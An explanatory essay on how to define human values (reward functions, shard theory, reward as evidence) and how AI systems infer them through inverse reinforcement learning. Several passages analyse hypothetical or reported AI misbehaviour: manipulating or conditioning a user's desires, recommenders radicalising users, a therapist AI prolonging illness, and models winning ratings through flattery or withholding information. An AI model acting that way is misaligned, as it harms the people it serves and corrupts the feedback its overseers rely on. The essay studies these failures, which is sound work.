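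The question is difficult partly because "values" has two common uses. A contributor to the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* (2022) distinguishes everything a person wants from what she would name if asked about her deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect. Cigarettes are among Ana's values in the first sense but not in the second. Both uses are legitimate, but an engineer who wants a system to find values in the second sense will be disappointed if it finds them in the first.

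Choices are the easiest of these states to observe, but Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that they make a poor definition of values. He cites an experiment in which children pointed to one of two trays, knowing they would get the other. Three-year-olds often pointed to the tray with five treats and so got the tray with two. If we defined the children's values by their choices, we would have to conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

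Choices also don't show people's reasons, which we need to know when circumstances change. American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to any height. After the invention of the airplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that landowners lost little that mattered to them, while everyone gained a new way to travel. But a system could not have inferred this from landowners' preference for unlimited ownership alone.

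Three questions help compare the other candidates: whether Ana could be mistaken about her values, what happens when learning changes them, and whether the system would do best, by its own measure, if it tampered with her brain. If her values are simply her choices, she can never choose against them, and every change of habit is a change of values. The system could also succeed by giving her habits that were easy to satisfy.

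### Would a high-reward life be a good life?

Butlin assesses the innate reward function with a test that he thinks any candidate should pass. A life that scores highly on a measure derived from the candidate states should be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good, so he uses a list of things that many of them think are good for people whether or not they want them. The list includes pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, and excellence in work and play. He is also wary of any candidate that would give a high score to life in something like the experience machine.

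He finds some grounds for optimism. The reward function describes a person's most fundamental values in one sense, because she learned her other values from it and would have learned different ones in different circumstances. A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little injury or illness. If the rewards of company depend on having real friends and family, it would include good relationships too, and happiness would presumably follow. The goods most likely to be missing are knowledge, achievement and excellence. But if progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers on curiosity believe, such a life would also involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities.

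This result is better than one might expect from a list that starts with food and pain. It might be enough for what *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* calls a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. But people have to learn to value particular friends and work. A system that served only Ana's reward function could therefore move her abroad without counting it as a loss, provided she had equally good new friends and improved just as fast at a new trade, even though Ana would consider the loss enormous. So a life could be good for her in all the ways Butlin lists and still lack nearly everything she cares about.

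The assumption about real friends is also doubtful. Innate circuits can respond only to signs of friendship, such as smiles and attention, and a good enough actor could supply those.

Butlin has three doubts of his own. One is based on the computer scientist Andrew Barto's account of where a learner ends and its environment begins. Because an animal's brain generates its own reward signals, Barto treats the learner as a homunculus inside the animal and the rest of the brain as part of its environment. If that is right, the learner gets only a reward signal from a friend's company, and an electrode could deliver a stronger one. Brain stimulation might then produce the highest-scoring life.

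It is also uncertain how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is the same as reward, any sufficiently pleasant life would score highly, including one in an experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward. Berridge's experiments make it hard to equate pleasure with dopamine activity, but they don't settle which of these views is correct.

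Finally, people may not have a reward function. Many researchers think the brain has several systems for learning values, and these might respond to different rewards. The theory might also be a poor model of people. If Juechems and Summerfield are right that goals create rewards, no innate list could include everything that rewards Ana.

De Font-Reaulx (2026) also objects, in *Evidentialism about Reward*, that if people were trying to get innate reward, science and love would be mere means to triggering innate reward signals. This is the familiar complaint against psychological hedonism. It is a good objection to a theory of motivation, but less of a problem for Butlin, who asks what an AI system should promote rather than what Ana wants.

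Someone's innate rewards don't fully determine what she values, because that also depends on how her brain categorizes situations. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 4 from a cigarette break with colleagues and 0 from a cigarette alone, and has equal numbers of each. If her brain puts all cigarettes in one category, their learned value will settle at about 2, and she will want one even when she is alone. If it distinguishes the two situations, it will learn values of 4 and 0 from the same rewards, and she will want a cigarette only when she is with colleagues.

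If we define Ana's values as her reward function, she can be badly mistaken about them, since she can't inspect that function. One advantage of this definition is that ordinary learning doesn't change the reward function. But of the candidate definitions, it probably gives a system the most reason to tamper with her brain.

### Concepts that carry feelings

Sotala defines values as learned concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. As a result, she comes to value the concept, and the situations it covers, for their own sake. The brain records a concept's value at least partly by attaching a pleasant or unpleasant feeling to it. Ana, for example, has struggled with thousands of sentences and felt pleased when one finally came right. She now has a concept of getting a sentence right, and the thought of it appeals to her before she starts writing.

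Some of Sotala's evidence comes from a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. Researchers examined how it represented *Space Invaders* and found that situations of similar value lay close together even when they looked quite different. Sotala also points out that feelings spread from one concept to another much as learned values do. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest the zoo. This makes it plausible that feelings track learned value, but the program presumably learned values without having any feelings.

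Sotala separates intrinsic values from instrumental ones in an unusual way. He counts a value as intrinsic if it would survive the loss of the reward that produced it, and as instrumental if it would then lose its appeal. But as the reply to Slote showed, a desire for something as an end might still fade without reward. Sotala's test is useful for measuring how durable a value is, but it doesn't show what the person is aiming at.

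He accepts that the brain's learned values may include both "wanting" and "liking", but concentrates on "liking", because wants that we don't enjoy seem more like compulsions. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Under it, Ana's craving for her fifteenth cigarette of the day wouldn't count as a value, as she would hope. But it may be wrong to also exclude her desire to spend hours checking legal terms, which she doesn't enjoy but would be ashamed to skip.

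On this account, Ana can be mistaken about her values, because any concept can be a value, including concepts she isn't aware of using. The account also implies that values will change. If the system were unsure how she would feel about a new way of life, it could estimate how much reward she would get from it, and so how much she would come to value it. This could be useful if she were thinking of moving to the country, but the same method could lead the system to recommend heroin addiction.

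Sotala's safeguard is to have the system judge its actions by her values as well, so it must not rewrite her brain unless those values support doing so. This is sensible, but it works only if the system already understands her values well, and it offers less protection against gentle influence. Sotala notes that the order in which someone thinks about moral dilemmas could determine her conclusions. He would let a system nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy, if her present values support this. A system that could choose the order might change her values greatly through steps that each seemed fine to her at the time.

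The account is weakest at explaining why Ana keeps smoking. Sotala can describe her wish to quit as a bad feeling attached to the concept of being a smoker, or a good one attached to quitting. But he acknowledges that this doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes, and that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

### Shard theory

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory in which such conflicts are normal. They think values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that particular contexts activate. In a summary with the same title, CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. Her reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. She develops a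 "friendship-shard" that inclines her to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby. The theory fits well with Turner's argument that a learner need not pursue the reward that trained it.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) uses it to explain a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar. When no alcohol is in sight, his other shards govern his plans, and he stays away from the bar. Once he sees a drink, the drinking shard takes over. Ana may likewise walk home by a route with no tobacconist, then smoke as soon as a colleague offers her a cigarette. The overview says most people avoid heroin for much the same reason Turner gave for their avoiding wireheading. They foresee that the drug would strengthen one influence until that influence overrode everything else they care about.

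This is a plausible description of how people behave, but a strange definition of values. If every such influence is a value, then smoking is one of Ana's values just as translating is. She may misjudge which influences move her, but she can't correctly say that smoking isn't really one of her values. Learning also changes shards all the time, and nothing underneath them stays fixed.

Whether shard theory favours tampering depends on which shards the system is supposed to serve. Ana's current shards would mostly count against having her brain rewired. But if the system only has to satisfy whatever shards she ends up with, it could remove any that are hard to satisfy. The same choice between current and later values arises in any theory where values can change, and shard theory offers no particular reason for choosing either.

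*Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compares shard theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds a good match with conditioning, in which animals learn to respond to whatever has accompanied a reward. But it notes that people also learn by deliberately directing their attention, connecting experiences from very different contexts into one view of the world, and imitating others from infancy. Most of the concepts in people's long-term plans probably come from what they have seen and heard rather than from their own rewards. The overview also finds that shard theory has no good explanation for how people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment.

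### Values learned from other people

Ana cares about being faithful to an author's voice. She learned this concept from hearing her teachers and other translators talk about it, rather than through rewards, as a baby might discover juice. Some researchers think most human values are likewise concepts that people acquire through language and culture, with only a loose connection to innate rewards.

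On this view, a child first learns to predict how the people around her use words such as "fair", "loyal" and "lazy", much as she does with "chair". People praise and blame each other in these terms, so some of the concepts come to attract her and others to repel her. Later she can make plans by asking herself what a loyal person would do. Innate rewards still matter when she is hungry or in pain, but they give her little guidance once her basic needs are met, so she then relies on these concepts.

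Culture can also teach values with little explicit instruction. Sotala describes temples in Orissa, India, that are divided into zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, and bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, but only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggests that children who grow up among such rules later find ideas like sacredness and asceticism natural and self-evident.

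The view easily explains why people's values contradict each other, since cultures contain contradictory ideals. It also explains how a conversation can change someone's values in an afternoon without any reward for acting differently. And it allows Ana to be mistaken about her own values: she might sincerely profess an ideal of thrift that has almost no effect on what she does. But the view is incomplete, because no ideal she has learned explains why she craves a cigarette that she finds disgusting.

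It also makes tampering easier, because tampering no longer requires an electrode. If Ana keeps hearing about a cause alongside things she already loves, some of their appeal may transfer to it, as advertisers and propagandists know. An AI system that talked with her every day could do the same. A system trained on human writing might learn very well what people mean by "loyalty", but it couldn't infer from that how much Ana cares about being loyal, and asking her at length might change the answer.

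### Reward as evidence about values

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proposes an alternative that starts from a common experience. People often report that they thought they wanted something, tried it, and found that they didn't. This suggests that they have beliefs about their own values, and that these beliefs can be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell think felt reward is the evidence for these beliefs, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, and is distinct from the values themselves.

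In their example, a diner eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises it again, although this news gives him no reward. Finally, he reflects that he has an innate aversion to putting insects in his mouth. He would have felt disgusted whatever his values were, so the disgust is poor evidence about them, and he partly discounts it.

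Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Suppose he starts with a 20% probability that his values really count against eating escamoles and, independently, a 30% probability that he has an innate aversion to them. Either would cause disgust, and nothing else would. Once he feels disgust, the probability that his values count against escamoles is

$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.2}{0.44} \approx 0.45.$$

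If he then becomes certain that he has the innate aversion, the probability falls back to 0.2, because the aversion is enough to explain the disgust.

Ana can reason about nicotine in the same way. She knows that it acts on her reward system whatever she values, so the rush from a cigarette is weak evidence about her values. She has no such obvious alternative explanation for her satisfaction with a good page. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), a sequel by Wentworth and Lorell, compares a drug rush to a television screen whose left half suddenly turns blue. Viewers conclude that the set is faulty, not that half of the object on screen has become a blue square.

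This gives the proposal a clear advantage over the reward function. A system that stimulated Ana's brain would produce false evidence about her values without giving her more of what she values.

Wentworth and Lorell also distinguish changes in values from changes in beliefs about them. If a woman's rewards are consistently different after she has a child, her values have changed. If an ambitious man discovers that he hates stepping on other people and would always have hated it, he has only learned something about himself.

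One commenter on the original post objects that someone who tries something and is disappointed has learned about that thing, not about his values. The commenter adds that a teenager who later abandons his ideals has changed, rather than discovered what he had always valued. The commenter is sometimes right. If Ana took a job in publishing and hated it, she might have learned that the job is mostly meetings. But she might have known that already, and learned that she minds meetings more than she thought.

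It is harder to say what the beliefs are about. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist but about whom people can still make discoveries. On their view, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes most of her rewards, not because they are an object somewhere in the brain. They accept that there may be no such set. Another commenter points out that a man who loves singing but finds it meaningless when he is ill could conclude either that the illness distorts the evidence about his values or that he values singing only while healthy. If there is no underlying fact about his values that his rewards reflect, it is unclear why he should prefer either description.

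Byrnes makes a related objection to the treatment of drugs. Some users say they love a drug, rather than that it interferes with their reward system. He thinks the difference depends on whether they like the idea of *themselves* pursuing it, which may depend on social pressure. If so, Ana regards the nicotine rush as false evidence partly because she already dislikes being a smoker, which she didn't learn from her rewards.

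A sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to do it presents a similar problem. Wentworth and Lorell reply that he can explain away the enjoyment as a hardwired response. In 2025 a critic of Wentworth's later posts offered a harder case, in which the sadist thinks torturing animals is wrong only because his parents and everyone else taught him so. His reward then seems to show that he values torture, while his conscience seems to be other people's opinion. And if we may explain away any hardwired reward, we may also explain away the loving father's delight in his daughter's smile, which probably has an innate source. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need a reason other than innateness to discount an innate aversion to insects but not an innate fondness for one's children.

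### What is the evidence about?

De Font-Reaulx gives a more general version of the proposal. In the standard theory, reward corrects the learner's estimates of value and is also what the learner tries to maximize. He argues that in people, reward signals correct the estimates, but the mind tries to maximize something else, a hidden quantity he calls "basic value". He compares this with vision, where light on the retina helps the brain represent something beyond the retina, such as the distance to a tree.

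He also rejects the view that reward consists in achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. He argues that people could learn these goals only if their learning already had a target, and the goals were supposed to provide that target. A defender could answer that innate rewards provide the first target and that learned goals add to it, as they seemed to in McDougle's experiment.

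De Font-Reaulx shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the ordinary prediction-error rule can still lead a learner to the right values if the reward signal matches basic value on average. The rule fails if the signal is consistently wrong in one direction. For example, someone whose basic value depends on healthy eating, but whose reward signal responds to sugar, will never learn what to eat from the signal alone. Smoking more would not correct Ana's estimate either, but she could revise it by reasoning, as people do when they want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

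We can call the signal misleading, though, only if there is something it misrepresents. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that motivates a person in proportion to its size. He adds that nothing in the world has to correspond to it, just as a man could devote his life to holiness even if nothing is holy. But cigarettes motivate Ana strongly, and if basic value is only whatever her mind represents when it motivates her, it is hard to see what mistake the nicotine causes. De Font-Reaulx treats what would make these representations accurate as a separate question, but an AI system meant to help Ana would need an answer to it.

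He also concludes that every motivation has the same aim, to track expected basic value, and that nothing has intrinsic or instrumental value "full stop". Taken literally, this resembles the hedonism he rejects, with basic value in place of pleasure. The father would want his daughter's recovery for the basic value it offered. De Font-Reaulx could reply that basic value, like the points DEDRA gives her plans, is only the measure by which the father's mind compares outcomes. The father could then want his daughter's recovery for its own sake, but he would no longer be aiming at basic value.

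Sometimes there may be no hidden fact about what a person values. Another contributor to the 2022 discussion argues that whether a motive is a bias or a fundamental value can depend on the person's other motives and how she sees herself. People deciding whether to go skiing or stay home may start describing staying home as "lazy and boring" instead of "warm and cozy" until one choice feels like their own. If Ana is still making up her mind about smoking in this way, a system that asks her what she really values may help create the answer it records.

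## Inferring what people value from what they do

A system can't directly observe most of Ana's states, whichever ones an engineer counts as her values. It can observe that she buys cigarettes, turns down some translations and stays up late working on others. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for inferring what a person is after from behaviour like this. The program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns how to act.

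### Working backwards from choices

The usual method has four steps:

1. Record the situations a person was in and what she did in each.
2. Assume a decision rule that connects rewards to choices. The most common rule is that she is more likely to choose an option the more reward it leads to in total.
3. Take a trial reward function, and work out how someone with those rewards would behave under the rule.
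4. Adjust the reward function until the predicted behaviour matches what she did.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists independently developed nearly the same method. One group used it to predict how Danish car owners would respond to taxes that Denmark had never tried. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

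The reward function in this method is a modeller's summary of someone's choices, a set of numbers that reproduces those choices when combined with the assumed rule. The Google engineers didn't have to suppose that a quiet road sets off a cyclist's dopamine neurons, or that cyclists want only pleasure.

The summary also depends on the rule we assume people choose by. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't choose as the model assumes, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Even a perfect fit proves little because, as Rawat and Rust point out, we can always fit someone's behaviour exactly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. This amounts to saying that Ana finds it rewarding to do whatever she usually does.

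Such a function fails when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter always turns left at the bakery because the bridge she takes to work is that way. A function that rewards turning left fits her behaviour as well as one that rewards getting to work, but if the bridge closes, only the second predicts that she will turn right. It therefore helps to observe people in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each and the person follows the assumed rule. The same ambiguity affects research on language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which tries to reconstruct what a model's training rewarded, states that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

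### What a 73% choice can mean

The harder problem is that we don't know the rule. Suppose Ana can either smoke after lunch (A) or go without (B), and she smokes 73% of the time. A common rule is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-bd}},$$

where $d$ is how much better A is for her and $b$ is how reliably she chooses the better option. If $b$ is 0 she might as well toss a coin, and if it is very large she almost always picks what is better for her. A probability of 73% tells us that $b \times d$ is about 1, but not what either number is.

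| $b$ | $d$ | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Smoking is better for her, and she is not very reliable |
| 2 | 0.5 | Smoking is better for her by half as much, and she is more reliable |
| −1 | −1 | Smoking is worse for her, and she tends to choose what is worse |

These readings call for different actions. If getting her a cigarette meant giving up something worth 0.7 to her, a helpful system would get her the cigarette on the first reading but not on the second. On the third, it would hide the cigarettes.

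Watching her for ten thousand lunches would only give a more precise estimate of the product. Her other choices help a little. If she picks coffee over tea 88% of the time, then $b \times d$ is about 2 for that choice. Assuming she is equally reliable about drinks and cigarettes, the difference in value between coffee and tea is twice that between smoking and not smoking. But if $b$ is negative, she actually prefers tea to coffee and not smoking to smoking.

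A negative $b$ can describe real choices, such as those of the three-year-olds who pointed to the treats they wanted and so lost them. We can tell that they made a mistake because we assume that children want more treats, but it is harder to know what to assume about what smokers want.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They treat a person as a combination of a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, is then

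$$\pi = p(R).$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. So Ana might care only about collecting stamps and be very bad at it. Unlike with the commuter, observing Ana in new circumstances can't rule this out, because $\pi$ already includes what she would do in all of them. Without any assumptions about the planner, a system that tries to serve her can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

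This may seem a cheap result, since scientists routinely face many explanations of the same data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three silly explanations of Ana's behaviour then turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

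- She values nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She values not doing what she does, and always fails.

Each explanation is only slightly longer than a description of her behaviour. No correct explanation can be much shorter than that description, because we can work out how she behaves from any correct explanation.

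A sensible explanation seems to need more. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her, and these details can be quite arbitrary. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture. But even if they are wrong about it, simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image. The sensible account of the father is that he wants his daughter to recover and is fairly good at helping her. The mirror image is that he wants her to stay ill and is bad at it in exactly the corresponding way. To get from one to the other, a programmer only has to add two minus signs. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible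 explanation is a single character.)

Nobody watching the father would take the second explanation seriously. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think an AI system needs some too. The result shows that more data and computing power won't be enough to infer people's values, though it doesn't show that those values are unknowable. A modest assumption, such as that people don't generally pursue the opposite of what they want, would rule out the mirror image but wouldn't identify which of Ana's choices are the exceptions.

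### Potato chips and long sessions

When someone "wants" something without "liking" it, how much of it she consumes is poor evidence of what she would endorse, so such cases are an obvious place to look for exceptions.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to the host of a party. A guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will take it away. They show that a platform could make the same mistake even if its only aim were to make its users happy, though many people blame the hours users regret on platforms' pursuit of advertising revenue.

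In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. An item such as a video is worth $v$ to the reflective side on average, while the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item there is a probability $q$ that, on reflection, the user still wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that the item makes her go on to the next one regardless, which they call "moreishness". The expected length of a session is

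$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the first part is the items she is glad to see and the second is those she sees after she has had enough. Her expected net benefit is

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Suppose $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, and the platform starts with $q = 0.8$ and no moreishness.

| Content | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
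| Holds her interest for longer ($q = 5/6$) | 6 | 6 |
| More moreish ($p = 0.5$) | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish ($p = 0.8$) | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate ($p = 5/6$) | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps changing the content to make her want more, her sessions will get longer until the visits are worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she stays away, so the user who seemed most devoted would suddenly delete her account.

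The model doesn't show how often platforms are in this position. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that some moreish content is also good, just as a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. The impulsive side of the user in their model also isn't quite Berridge's "wanting", since it could equally be habit or short-sightedness. And they simply decide to count the reflective side's preferences as the user's own. That seems right for potato chips, but if a man feels guilty about every hour he doesn't work, his reflective side may underestimate how much his evenings in front of the television are worth to him.

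### Mistaking a means for an end

A system can also infer the wrong values from sensible choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might love vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. If she loves them, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants the health benefits, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

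The paper uses a simple example to show how serious this mistake can be. The example has three situations, which we can describe in terms of Ana's work. Most of the time she is waiting for a book to translate, which is worth 0 to her per day, and each day there is a 1% chance that the proofs of one arrive. Checking proofs is tedious and worth −1 per day. If she finishes them, the book comes out the next day, which is worth 100, and then she waits again. She can also keep checking the same proofs for as long as she likes.

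Suppose a system infers her rewards correctly, except that it gives checking proofs a reward of 5 because she is always keen to start. A full cycle takes 102 days on average.

| | Finish the proofs each time | Check proofs for ever |
|---|---|---|
| True reward per day | (−1 + 100)/102 ≈ 0.97 | −1 |
| Inferred reward per day | (5 + 100)/102 ≈ 1.03 | 5 |

The system would keep her checking proofs forever, which is the worst possible outcome for her, even though its estimate for proofs was off by only 6 on a scale where a book is worth 100.

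Common methods are prone to this error. They typically compare short stretches of behaviour and assume that people choose the stretch with more reward in it. But people also consider what comes next. Ana prefers a day of proofs to another day of waiting because a book will follow. The paper proves that if people choose this way, and the system compares single steps that together connect all the situations, then with unlimited data it will learn how much reward each situation leads to and treat that as the reward itself.

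Something like this happened when researchers trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using rewards inferred from people. To finish the level, the program had to use a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper also imagines an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist their compulsions, at first perhaps for a minute and then for longer. A system that valued the early successes for their own sake might keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming and the successes would end.

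This mistake does the most harm when the end is rare and the means is easy to repeat. Engineers can reward progress safely if they reward a program for reaching a promising situation and take the reward back when it leaves, because then the program gains nothing by lingering. But a system that learns from choices has no guarantee that its errors will cancel out in this way. It would do better to look for cases where the means is still available but no longer serves the end, as psychologists do when they spoil a rat's food. If Ana stops checking the proofs as soon as the publisher cancels the book, she didn't want to check them for their own sake.

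### When the system changes the desire

So far Ana's values have stayed fixed while the system infers them. But people learn many of their desires, and a system that chooses what they see and hear every day can affect what they learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose preferences such a system should serve.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He currently rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then rate each further showing at +100. Whether the system should show them depends on whether his current ratings or his later ones count.

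| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, since the second showing cancels the first loss and the third puts it ahead |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even if it can act only once |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, draws him back in whenever he has doubts |
| Every version of Bob | Does nothing, since no other policy suits them all |

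Carroll and colleagues argue that systems which recommend content to maximize clicks over time are roughly in the first row. Making such a system optimize only for immediate clicks does not reliably prevent bad influence, because some forms of it, such as clickbait, get clicks immediately.

The third row matches how the father and the pacifist judged the pills that would have changed their desires, but another example, adapted from Parfit, counts against it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will come to hate it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him for the rest of his life, even though he hated it.

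Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives they compare either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is bad. Many parents would approve of the same pattern if it involved a reluctant child coming to love piano lessons instead of the conspiracy theories.

A system that is fairly sure of a person's values might still change them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with an argument like Pascal's wager. Suppose a system can either help Ana in ordinary ways, which is worth 10 units by her present values, or condition her to crave something very easy to supply, which is worth 0 by her present values and 2,000 by the new ones. If it gives the new values even a 1% chance of being the ones that count, conditioning her has an expected worth of 20, so it will choose that over ordinary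 help.

People's behaviour can also change without interference, because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this case, and notes that the earlier work it cites on modelling human error assumes that how a person chooses stays the same.

### Modelling people's mistakes

One remedy is to build known mistakes into the decision rule. If a system accounts for Ana's tendency to give too little weight to next year, it needn't conclude from her smoking that she doesn't care about her lungs. Researchers have done this for a few errors, including short-sighted planning, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) continues that work. But a system may seriously misjudge what people value if its designers leave out an important bias. Rawat and Rust also report that there is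 relatively little research on people who are not fully rational.

Behavior is much easier to interpret when we already know either what a person wants or how well they pursue it. Economists who studied professional tennis could assume that servers want to win, so they could infer from poor choices of where to serve that the players had mistaken beliefs about what works. With Ana, we know neither what she is trying to achieve nor how well she is doing it.

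*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests the more general assumption of "resource rationality", that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A system that assumed this would give more weight to choices people make after long thought, such as Ana's decision one weekend to quit smoking, than to a cigarette she lights because she sees a lighter. The assumption would make the mirror-image father very improbable. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it is the kind of assumption they think we need. It is also imperfect, since addicts can put weeks of careful thought into getting a drug they wish they didn't want.

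### Asking people

A system could also ask Ana, who would say that she wishes she didn't smoke. Such answers are often the best evidence available, and the system shouldn't ignore them in favour of what she buys. But answering is also behaviour, so inferring her values from her answers requires assuming that she is sincere and knows what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

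A system that learns by asking people can also manipulate their answers. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of answers they have just read, which Carroll and colleagues liken to letting Bob judge at the end. A model can earn good judgements by giving good answers, but also by flattering people or hiding information from them.

### Looking inside the decision

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can reveal her motive when her choice alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman, also called Alice, playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he does hold it. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand,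 but both lead her to call. If we could see that she was calculating the odds from the cards and calling because they favoured her, we would know that she wanted the money.

Brain activity might provide evidence like this, for instance about whether Ana is acting out of habit or pursuing a goal. But Alice's case is easy only because Armstrong and Mindermann write out her reasoning as a computer program with labelled parts. Brains have no such labels, so researchers must first work out what each pattern of activity represents. They can't do this from the dopamine signal, which is much the same for apple and juice. Even if a perfect scan separated Ana's "wanting" from her "liking", someone would still have to decide which of them a system should serve.

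### Aiming at a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether preferences are the right target, even if a system could infer them perfectly. A preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons for the ranking, which a system would have needed in the case of the landowners and the airplane. People also construct many preferences on the spot from values such as honesty or beauty, and sometimes they have no ranking at all. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good. Reward functions normally score each moment separately, so they also can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what one said earlier.

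The paper concludes that inferring rewards suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. More general systems should follow norms that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms. People already expect professionals to follow similar norms. A good doctor would tell Ana plainly what smoking does and offer to help her quit, but wouldn't trick her into stopping or try to make her want different things. The doctor can do this without deciding whether the craving or the wish to quit is what Ana really values.

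This seems a better aim for a system that many people use. It also deals most directly with the problem of influence, because a norm can forbid manipulation whichever version of Bob would be pleased with the result. But people disagree about norms too, and those with the most power may dominate the negotiation. The system would also still have to infer what people want because, as the paper points out, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. An assistant that thought the father wanted trips to the pharmacy for their own sake could follow every rule of good conduct and still be little help to him.
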